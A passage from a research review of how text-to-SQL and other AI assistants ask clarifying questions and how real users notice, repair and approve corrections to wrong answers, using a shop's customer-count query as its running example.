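| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

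On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but after 30% of the work most of the benefit was gone. Gulati and colleagues explain this with the limit

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where V(t) is the value of the reply at time t and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If 60% of the agent's work rests on the wrong assumption, the reply keeps at most 40% of its value. This supposes that the agent can't redo the work. A report that only reads from the database does no lasting damage, so a late reply mainly costs time.

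The detailed results in Gulati and colleagues' paper don't support the abstract's general claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The claim fits the input tasks on MCP-Atlas, where the drop from 0.33 to 0.25 is about two cases out of 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, even a reply at 90% was clearly better than no reply. A third set of tasks was so hard that timing made little difference.

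In another 300 sessions, the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through. By those points, the best moment for a question about the goal had passed. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, so asking more often didn't make up for other weaknesses.

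### How many questions to allow

BIRD-Interact and Sphinteract count every question as equal. But a manager can answer "Logged in, or bought something?" in two seconds, while a question about two similar column names may send her to a colleague. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore measured the attention that questions take up in customer-service and shopping tasks. Their cost for a conversation is

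A = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)],

where the sum runs over the questions, r is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy a question is to read, and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how much the answer is worth. An LLM assigns both scores. A clear question that only the user can answer might get r = 18 and v = 9 and cost 1.2. An equally clear question whose answer is already in the database might get v = 1 and cost 2.

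To check the formula, two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation that scored higher on the formula more tiring in 75% of their judgements. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice little better than chance. But the annotators only read the conversations and didn't have to reply in the middle of their own work.

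Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions an agent could ask. They tested eight models on four kinds of task, with simulated users who gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation and earned 49.4 of 100 points for the task.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Points lost | Gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
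| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure of the loss from limiting questions, because agents that asked nothing already earned roughly 35 points. An agent allowed one question kept 86% of the total score but lost half of the gain from asking.

Whether a company should accept that loss depends on its model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as many points per unit of attention as any of the other six. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With attention valued at three points per unit, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. A company that upgrades its model may therefore want to let it ask more questions.

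An instruction to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information rule from Dong and colleagues, which didn't reduce it at all. In the original experiments, that rule had matched or beaten nearly every alternative. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues' version weighed the burden of a question against how much the reply would reveal about the user's needs, rather than how much it would improve the outcome. Under that version, the shop's system could still ask about customers in Norway even when the shop has none there.

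Adding a review step worked better. Before asking each question, the model checked a record of what the user had already said and what the agent had looked up, and dropped the question if the record already answered it. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of points. Without the record, the review made the results worse.

In the shopping tasks, the review also sometimes treated options on a product page as if the user had chosen them. A correction loop in a query system could make the same mistake if it found "active means logged in" in a colleague's stored query and concluded that the manager had already answered. Even agents without a limit discovered only 31.1% of what users wanted in these tasks, so they had more to gain from asking about the right things than from asking less.

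BIRD-Interact seems to show the opposite, since more turns kept helping. But its annotators made sure that nobody could solve a task without clarification, and a typical task in the full set has about four ambiguities. The customer-service agents, by contrast, could earn most of their points without asking. The right limit therefore depends on how much users leave out, which a company can learn only from the questions its own users ask.

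### Asking only if the reply would change the result

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built the most tightly controlled of these tests, a guessing game based on a collection of shopping dialogues. A user refers to "that jacket", and the model has a list of the items this could mean. It may ask up to three questions about properties such as brand or price before it picks one. A right choice adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1.

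A wrong choice is therefore 2 points worse than a right one. By the break-even rule from decision theory, the model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure and one question would identify the right choice. A question is clearly worthwhile when two jackets are equally likely, but not when only one jacket is on the list, because no reply could change the choice.

Without special training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of the cases that did. It scored 0.486 on average, compared with 0.584 for a version that never asked. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the model to identify an item, and many of its questions were offers to put something in the cart. Its failure to ask which jacket the user meant is more relevant to a query system.

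Khebour and Krishnaswamy then separated the decision to ask from the writing of the question. In their method, BACE, one model writes a possible question and a possible answer, and a small trained component picks between them. BACE scored 0.940, and a model trained to imitate perfect play scored 0.938. Imitation requires someone to work out the best move at every step, while BACE learns from the final outcome.

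BACE learned to ask as long as more than one item remained possible, and over 99% of its decisions fit this rule. The rule works because the game supplies a complete list of possibilities. A query system first has to produce its own list of what "active" could mean, and the labelled test sets suggest that this is the harder part. It can then ask as long as the remaining readings would return different results.

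### Showing several readings instead

A system with such a list can skip the question, run a query for each reading and let the manager choose, as with the labelled answers Xu and colleagues tested.

*Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) writes out the possible readings of a question in plain language before producing any SQL. For "return the rating of each hotel", these include the number of stars and the guests' reviews. An LLM lists the most obvious readings, a second model trained for the purpose adds missing ones, and a third turns each into a query. The training data for the second model comes from running the queries. If no query returns the result of a known reading, that reading must be missing from the LLM's list.

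On AmbiQT, a test set in which every question has two readings, the method found at least one reading for 92.3% of the questions and both for 53.2%. Without the second model, it found both for only 26.0%. On Ambrosia, which has different kinds of ambiguity, the full method found at least one reading for 84.4% of the questions and all of them for 18.8%. Even with readings written by people, the system produced all the correct queries for only 49.0% of the Ambrosia questions, so some of the failures came from writing the SQL.

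The user needs only the reading she has in mind. If she is equally likely to mean either one, the chance that the list contains it is the average of the two figures:

(92.3% + 53.2%) / 2 ≈ 73%.

So in about one case in four, the user would not find her intended meaning among the readings listed. This is less likely to happen if people usually mean the obvious reading, which the first model tends to list.

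*ODIN* (2025) describes a system that offers the user several queries and learns from the choice. To obtain different queries, it hides some of the tables and columns that earlier ones used, so the LLM has to try others. It then stores which tables and columns the user prefers. If the manager picks the query with purchases, the system can rank that kind of query higher next time, so one choice serves as both a clarification and a correction. As with any stored correction, this preference could lead the system to the wrong query when she does want logins.

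Showing the result of each reading is less work for the user than asking questions when there are two or three readings and each produces one number. She sees at once whether the difference matters, and if she leaves for a meeting, the results are there when she returns. Asking takes less effort when ambiguities combine. Four ambiguities with two readings each produce 16 possible results but need only four questions, or fewer if one answer makes another question unnecessary. Asking is also better when each query takes minutes, when the results are long tables, or when the request would change data. Saparina and Lapata suggest that users can ignore irrelevant readings, but they didn't test this with users.

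### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users in most of these tests reply immediately, know exactly what they want and never tire. CLARITY does include unhelpful replies, and REVOIR's tests include an inattentive user, but these simulated users are still programs that follow instructions, as is the model that wrote the feedback for Urban and colleagues.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares how 31 LLM simulators and 451 people interacted with the same agent on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators behaved more alike than the people did. They also cooperated more, gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated conversations higher than people did.

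*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which LLM played the user. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

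A gap of nine points is larger than many of the differences between models in the BIRD-Interact table. Tests with people do give the table's ranking some support, though. Huo and colleagues had experts play the user on 100 tasks with all seven models, and the success rates correlated at 0.84 with those from their simulator, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulator. With only seven models, the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance. The experts were also told what the user wanted, which makes their task easier than a real user's. Large gaps between models in the same test are therefore credible, but a company shouldn't expect the same success rates with its own staff.

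Conclusions about the best number of questions are much less certain. Zhang and colleagues reran part of their experiment with the original instructions, under which the simulated users volunteered more. GPT-6 Astra with one question and the review step gained 11.7 points with users who told only what they were asked, but lost 2.5 points with the more talkative users. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic. The 451 people in the comparison gave less information at the start than the simulators did, which hints that the less talkative users are closer to real ones. If people also give less information at the start to query systems, clarifying questions may help more in practice than tests with talkative simulators suggest.

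The finding that later questions add less probably holds for real users too. It appears in both Sphinteract and the customer-service tasks, and real users may tire of answering, which would make later questions even less useful. Results about whether a model asks at all are also fairly reliable, since they depend little on how the simulator replies. For example, Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in 100 sessions, so there were no simulated answers to affect that result.

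A small study of Sphinteract shows some of what the simulations leave out. Eleven people who knew SQL used the system on ten difficult questions, first to get the query they wanted themselves and then to reach a reference query they could see. In the second part, they solved about 90% of the questions. Across both parts, they needed an average of 2.18 rounds per question, compared with three or four for the simulated user. Instead of choosing a suggested answer, they typed their own about 45% of the time, which suggests that the options regularly missed what they meant. Some also complained, as a simulated user would not, that the system repeated questions they had already answered.

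One participant reported that "looking at the questions made me think about a better SQL query". A simulator with a fixed intent can't reproduce this effect. The shop's manager may not have decided what "active" means until the system asks her. In that case, the question helps her form the intent that a simulated user is given from the start.

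## Studies of real users and reviewers: how people check, correct and approve

Researchers have tested how well real people notice errors, correct them and answer clarifying questions, mostly in small experiments.

### Repairing a query that is known to be wrong

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, asked 26 people at a university to repair queries that text-to-SQL models had got wrong. Nine were novices in SQL and seven were experienced. For each query, they either edited the SQL directly or could use one of three aids: a step-by-step explanation, a diagram of the query, or a chatbot that asked them questions. They repaired 56% of the queries they didn't skip, so the rate for all queries is a little lower. A successful repair took about two minutes. They repaired 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. None of the aids made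 a significant difference.

The chatbot was Yao and colleagues' parser, which had done well in tests with a simulated user. People using it repaired 53% of the queries, compared with 55% for direct editing, and 16 of the 26 participants ranked it as the least useful option. The queries were also harder than in the original tests, so the switch to real users isn't the only reason the parser did worse.

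*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) describes STEPS, a system that explains a query in plain language one step at a time. If a step is wrong, the user edits the explanation and the system rewrites that part of the SQL. The simulated user always found the wrong step and described the right one perfectly. Real users were less accurate but still did better with STEPS than with competing tools.

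A pilot study for its successor, *SQLucid* (2024), found that people had trouble checking text explanations because they had to look up every table and column themselves. SQLucid therefore links the explanation to the data. In a study with 30 participants, people completed 85% of their tasks correctly with SQLucid and 56% with Yao and colleagues' parser, as reported in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025). This suggests that a good display can help, but the result comes from the tool's own designers and has not yet been tested independently.

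In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to fix faulty queries that even database experts would find difficult, with a limit of 20 minutes each. With ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, participants finished 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of those repairs were correct. With only a search engine, they finished 5 of 16 attempts and got 1 right. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because each person did only one task without ChatGPT.

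When the researchers gave the same queries directly to GPT-5.4, it repaired 90% to 100% of them, a higher rate than participants achieved with its help. One likely reason is that participants told it too little. Of the 60 prompts about SQL, 33 included neither the task's requirements nor the schema. Some participants, such as an undergraduate who asked for "just a small hint", withheld information on purpose because they wanted to solve the problem themselves.

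This supports designs like GenEdit's, in which the expert comments in words and a model writes the edit. The shop's analyst is valuable because she knows what type 9 means, and a current model can probably write the condition at least as well as she can. But nine of the 32 repairs that participants considered finished (28%) were wrong. If corrections at work were wrong that often, a store of them would be worse than the one in the earlier example, where 20% of entries were wrong. Ordinary corrections should be wrong less often, since these queries were unusually hard.

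### Noticing an error nobody has pointed out

People who are repairing a faulty query already know that something is wrong. The manager has no such warning.

Even people who can read SQL often accept wrong results. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave 20 of them the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints about which columns to use. Ten used a commercial query system based on GPT-4o and could inspect and edit its SQL, while the other ten wrote SQL by hand. The system's users spent 31% less time per query but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the others. With so few participants, that gap may be due to chance. BIRD's reference answers also contain many errors, so some answers counted as wrong were probably right.

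Most of the wrong answers were silent errors, and the participants' remarks gave little warning of them. In both groups, sounding pleased with a query was not a reliable sign of having got it right. A system that stores queries when users seem satisfied would therefore store many wrong ones.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people more like the shop's manager. Ten professionals with no programming background, from fields such as marketing and sales, read plain-language accounts of eight AI analyses of a company's sales data. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, the three best participants earned a bonus, and everyone had to restate the AI's method before judging it. Even so, participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and each of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

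They noticed faulty logic more often than omissions. For example, most didn't object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although a marketer could think of holidays without knowing statistics. Overlooking the shop's test accounts is the same kind of omission. If the system explains that it "counted customers who logged in from January to March", the manager can object to the logins or the dates, but the explanation doesn't mention test accounts, so she may not think of them.

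In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu split the accounts into numbered steps. Eight of nine participants who read these steps noticed that the AI had tested only one price instead of the range the task called for, compared with five of ten who had read the original paragraphs. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed, though the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. A longer explanation can evidently distract people from a simple mistake, so a query system may do better to state its choices briefly.

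People also tend to check the result only after something has made them suspicious. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts. They first looked at what the AI had done and, once something looked off, asked whether the result made sense. If 41,200 is close to what the manager expected, she may never ask whether it makes sense.

The most direct measurement of whether people notice errors unprompted comes from a study of everyday decisions, not database queries. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people consulted an AI assistant about purchases and plans, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Each person received three answers of about 200 words, two of which broke a stated requirement. No one mentioned errors to them beforehand, but the requirements stayed on the screen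 next to the answer.

Half of the participants received the answers directly. They later said they had noticed the specific problem in 50% of the faulty answers, and they named it in a written request for changes for 38% of them. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error. Finding the factual error required comparing the answer with its source. A wrong count of customers is more like the factual error, because the manager would have to check the database to find it.

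The table collects these rates. They measure different things, so they indicate a range and not a ranking.

| Study | What people had to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Repair a query known to be wrong | 56% |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Repair a complex query with ChatGPT's help | 53% of attempts |
| *SQLucid* | Reach a correct query with an explanation tool | 85% |
| Virk and Liu | Notice one obvious flaw in numbered steps | 8 of 9 people |
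| Zheng and colleagues | Notice a broken requirement without a warning | 50% |
| Zheng and colleagues, pilot | Notice a factual error | 1 of 21 people |

With the costs assumed for the shop, answering first and relying on later correction is worthwhile only if people notice about 83% of errors. Two results in the table exceed that, but one comes from a tool built to expose errors and the other from people who were warned and offered a bonus to look for an obvious flaw. None of these studies found people noticing errors at that rate unprompted.

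The required rate depends on what an unnoticed error costs, though. If it costs the shop 4 instead of 10, answering first is worthwhile once people notice a third of errors. The measured rates may therefore be high enough for a figure that somebody looks up out of curiosity, but they are far too low for one that goes to investors.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

People working together often act on an ambiguous instruction without asking what it means. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared people with LLMs in a building game set in Minecraft. One player, the architect, knows what the finished structure should look like but can't place blocks, so another player, the builder, places them on the architect's instructions. In the conversations studied, 16 phrases, such as "the red end" of a row, could refer to more than one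 object.

The human builders never asked directly about these phrases. They usually placed the blocks and then asked something like "like that?". They did ask beforehand when the instruction left out something they needed, such as the colour or direction of the blocks. When the researchers gave the same conversations to LLMs, Llama 3.3 generated a relevant question for five of the phrases. The prompt for the builder's role required a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so the comparison doesn't show that LLMs would ask more readily than people without such a prompt.

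The human strategy suits the game because the architect sees each block as it appears and knows where it belongs. The architect therefore rarely misses a mistake, and moving a block takes only a few seconds. In one case, the builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work, but the mistake did little harm.

A query system that shows 41,200 and asks "Is this correct?" copies the strategy without those conditions. The manager doesn't know what the right number looks like, so she can only judge whether 41,200 is plausible. If the system instead said "I counted customers who logged in between January and March. Is that what you meant?" she could correct the meaning of "active" or the quarter, because she knows both.

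### How people respond to clarifying questions

The other half of the participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment answered two clarifying questions before they saw each answer. Each question offered two options, each with an advantage and a drawback, for example whether to install the lock themselves or have someone do it. Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10 on average, few found them an effort, and they felt better understood. They asked for changes based on personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions.

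But these participants then checked the answers less. They spent 55 seconds reading an answer, compared with 81 seconds for the group that had answered no questions. They accepted more of the faulty answers unchanged (52% compared with 39%) and more of the correct answers (76% compared with 61%). The gap between correct and faulty answers is about the same in both groups, which suggests that the questions made people more willing to accept any answer but no worse at telling good ones from bad.

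Participants were most likely to miss an error in a part of the answer that a clarifying question had covered. They accepted 60% of answers with such an error and 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. Each time, the system had followed their stated preference but failed to meet a separate requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install a lock themselves got a suitable one that would arrive a week too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a question makes people feel the matter is settled, or that an answer matching their own choice looks more carefully considered. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

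Something similar could happen at the shop. The system asks whether "active" means logging in or buying something, and the manager picks buying. The new query counts buyers but still includes the test accounts. Because she has just clarified what "active" means, she may be less likely to check whether the total includes accounts it shouldn't.

The earlier calculation of a question's value did not include this effect. Suppose that 30% of answers contain some other error, and that a clarifying question lowers the manager's chance of noticing it from 50% to 40%. The two groups in the experiment reported noticing these shares of errors, although the difference could be chance. With the shop's costs, each such error then costs 6.8 on average instead of 6, which adds 0.24 to the cost of every question. A question that used to cost 1 now costs 1.24, so it is still worth asking if its value is 1.8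 but not if its value is 1.1.

These participants saw only good questions, because two researchers had rated three candidates for each topic and kept the best. There is less evidence on poor questions. Zheng and colleagues cite research on web search in which good clarifying questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered them. Participants in the Sphinteract study often typed their own answers, so a system that offered only buttons would force some people to choose an answer they didn't mean.

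The accuracy of people's replies matters as much as whether they like the questions. Students without SQL experience got RTS's hardest questions about columns wrong often enough that, with the shop's costs, asking would barely be worthwhile. The manager should do better on a question about her own business, as long as the system uses her terms.

### Records of live use

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, while logs show how people behave in ordinary use. The available log studies, however, cover general chatbots and a coding agent, not query systems.

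*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled each user message after the first in 109 conversations for feedback. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with OpenAI's models, 30 of 34 second user messages contained feedback. *WildReward* (2026) found much less feedback in the same collection. Of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative.

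The definitions probably explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues counted complaints and corrections as negative feedback, but also rephrased requests and requests for missing information. If the manager asks for the same figure by country, that could count as negative feedback even if she was happy with the total. The lower figure is a safer guide for a company estimating how many usable corrections to expect.

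Finding these messages automatically is also difficult. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for feedback, it found 36% of the messages that contained any, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. A current model would probably do better, but even people don't always agree on what counts as feedback.

Praise can mislead as much as silence. In a second collection, where people try out and compare models, users often praised a model for going along with a request it should have refused. In a query system, "great, thanks" may only mean that the user got a number in time. Liu and colleagues also trained models on answers rewritten in light of users' complaints. Compared with training on answers rewritten without the complaints, this mostly helped on short test questions but hurt on longer ones. A correction loop would start from the same unreliable messages, although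 it doesn't retrain the model.

LLM assistants seem to rarely ask for clarification. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found clarifications in 2% of the assistants' messages and 6% of the users' messages. The paper describes LLMs as three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, but this compares assistants with users. In a collection of conversations between two people, one of whom played the assistant, the human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages.

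Users of the human assistants, though, corrected a misunderstanding in only 3% of messages, compared with 18% for users of LLMs. The human conversations involved simpler tasks, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the difference suggests that a good assistant doesn't have to ask often, provided it asks when the request is unclear. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of users' first replies corrected or rephrased something, and after such a reply, 30% of the next replies did too.

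Some newer systems ask users more questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

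The agent asks more when the work is harder, which is encouraging, but the counts don't show that it asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily, and Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories. Users often interrupted to add context, which suggests that Claude also missed occasions to ask.

Logs also leave out the people who matter most for studying silent errors. Liu and colleagues could study only conversations with a second message, so they missed anyone who left after the first answer, including the manager who copies 41,200 into her presentation and the colleague who gave up and called an analyst. Shaikh and colleagues recovered a few of the people who gave up by linking sessions from the same user. In 10.7% of these sessions, the user was repeating or fixing a request from the previous half hour. A correction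 loop that processes one conversation at a time would not connect the failed attempt with the better one.

In a log, a user who believes a wrong number looks the same as a user who is satisfied with a correct one. Researchers therefore can't use even a very large log to measure what share of errors people notice unless they separately check the uncorrected answers.

### Approval and automation bias

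An approval step adds another person who has to notice mistakes, and that person is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes helping overseers stay aware that they may rely on the output too much. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, but the rule wouldn't normally apply to counting a shop's customers. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

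Knowing that an AI makes mistakes may not help people much in catching them. Virk and Liu reminded participants of the AI's mistakes at every task, and they still missed serious flaws. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* reports experiments in which people relied on an AI more when checking took a lot of effort, and in which explanations could increase reliance whether or not the AI was right. Both can affect someone who approves corrections, because a proposed correction may come with a fluent explanation, and checking it properly means running queries against the data.

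Making people think about the problem before they see the AI's answer does help. At the shop, the approver could write down what the analyst's comment should change before seeing the edit that the model proposes. People may not welcome this. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment with several such measures in which participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A company that picks its approval screen by asking reviewers what they like could therefore choose one on which they catch few mistakes.

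Some evidence from live use suggests that people stop approving actions one by one. Claude Code asks users by default to approve each action. Anthropic found that new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were still monitoring the agent, but in a different way.

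That may be right, but interruptions would rise with automatic approval even if people watched no more closely, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one without interrupting. The study also does not measure how many mistakes got past either group. The strategy suits programming, where a failed test often exposes a mistake, better than it suits a store of corrections, where a wrong entry keeps producing plausible numbers.

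None of these studies measured the workload of people who approve stored corrections, but the repair experiments allow a rough estimate. Ning and colleagues' participants needed about two minutes per query, and Sullivan and colleagues' participants spent roughly 15 minutes per complex query. If the shop's staff submit 20 corrections a day, reviewing them carefully at those rates would take between 40 minutes and five hours. Checking a correction should be faster than writing one, but five hours is most of a working day for an analyst who has other duties.

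Automatic checks can take over part of this work. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an analytics system that checks, for example, whether a query applied the right period and the filters that a metric requires. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed them in one test were wrong, as were eight of 24 in another. The checks rely on the same written definitions as the rest of the system, so they can miss a mistake in a definition. An approver's time is therefore best spent on the definitions.

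### Fast reuse or slow approval

Approval stops some bad corrections from spreading but delays all the good ones, and a short calculation can compare the two effects. Let e be the share of corrections that are wrong and c the share of those that the approver catches. A wrong correction stays in use for T days before somebody removes it, and approval takes w days. If colleagues ask the question equally often every day, approval prevents more wrong answers than it causes when

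e × c × T > (1 − e) × w.

The left side represents the wrong answers that approval prevents, and the right side represents those that people receive while a good correction waits for approval. Suppose that 10% of corrections are wrong, a wrong one lasts 60 days and approval takes two days. Approval then prevents more wrong answers than it causes if the approver catches more than 30% of the wrong corrections. If she approves nearly everything out of habit, the company would be better off without the step, because it still delays good corrections. If the wait grows to a week, approval causes more wrong answers than it prevents, even if she catches every wrong correction.

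SQL experts at Arcwise caught about 61% of the flawed examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, which is the best available estimate of c and well above the 30% that the shop needs. But they were auditing a test set as a dedicated project, and an analyst who works through a queue between other tasks will probably catch fewer. In the experiment on everyday decisions, people noticed 40% to 50% of the errors, which leaves little margin above the required 30%.

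The formula counts all wrong answers equally, which favours speed. A wrong answer from an approved correction may do more harm than an ordinary one, because people have more reason to trust it. For the shop's monthly report to investors, the company may prefer to wait a week even if total wrong answers increase.

The system could also avoid part of the choice by applying a correction at once for the person who made it and, after approval, for everyone else. Databricks' Genie can similarly fix an answer for one user without changing the shared examples. While approval is pending, the system could tell other users that a colleague has disputed the figure. This notice requires no judgement from an approver, and it would give the manager a reason to doubt 41,200 that they couldn't get from the number alone.

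A company could test whether approval has become routine by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong correction to the queue and seeing whether the approver rejects it. If the approver lets it through, the company should remove it before the system can use it. The test would take little work, and a few dozen attempts would give the company its own estimate of c. None of the studies described here tried this on a query system.
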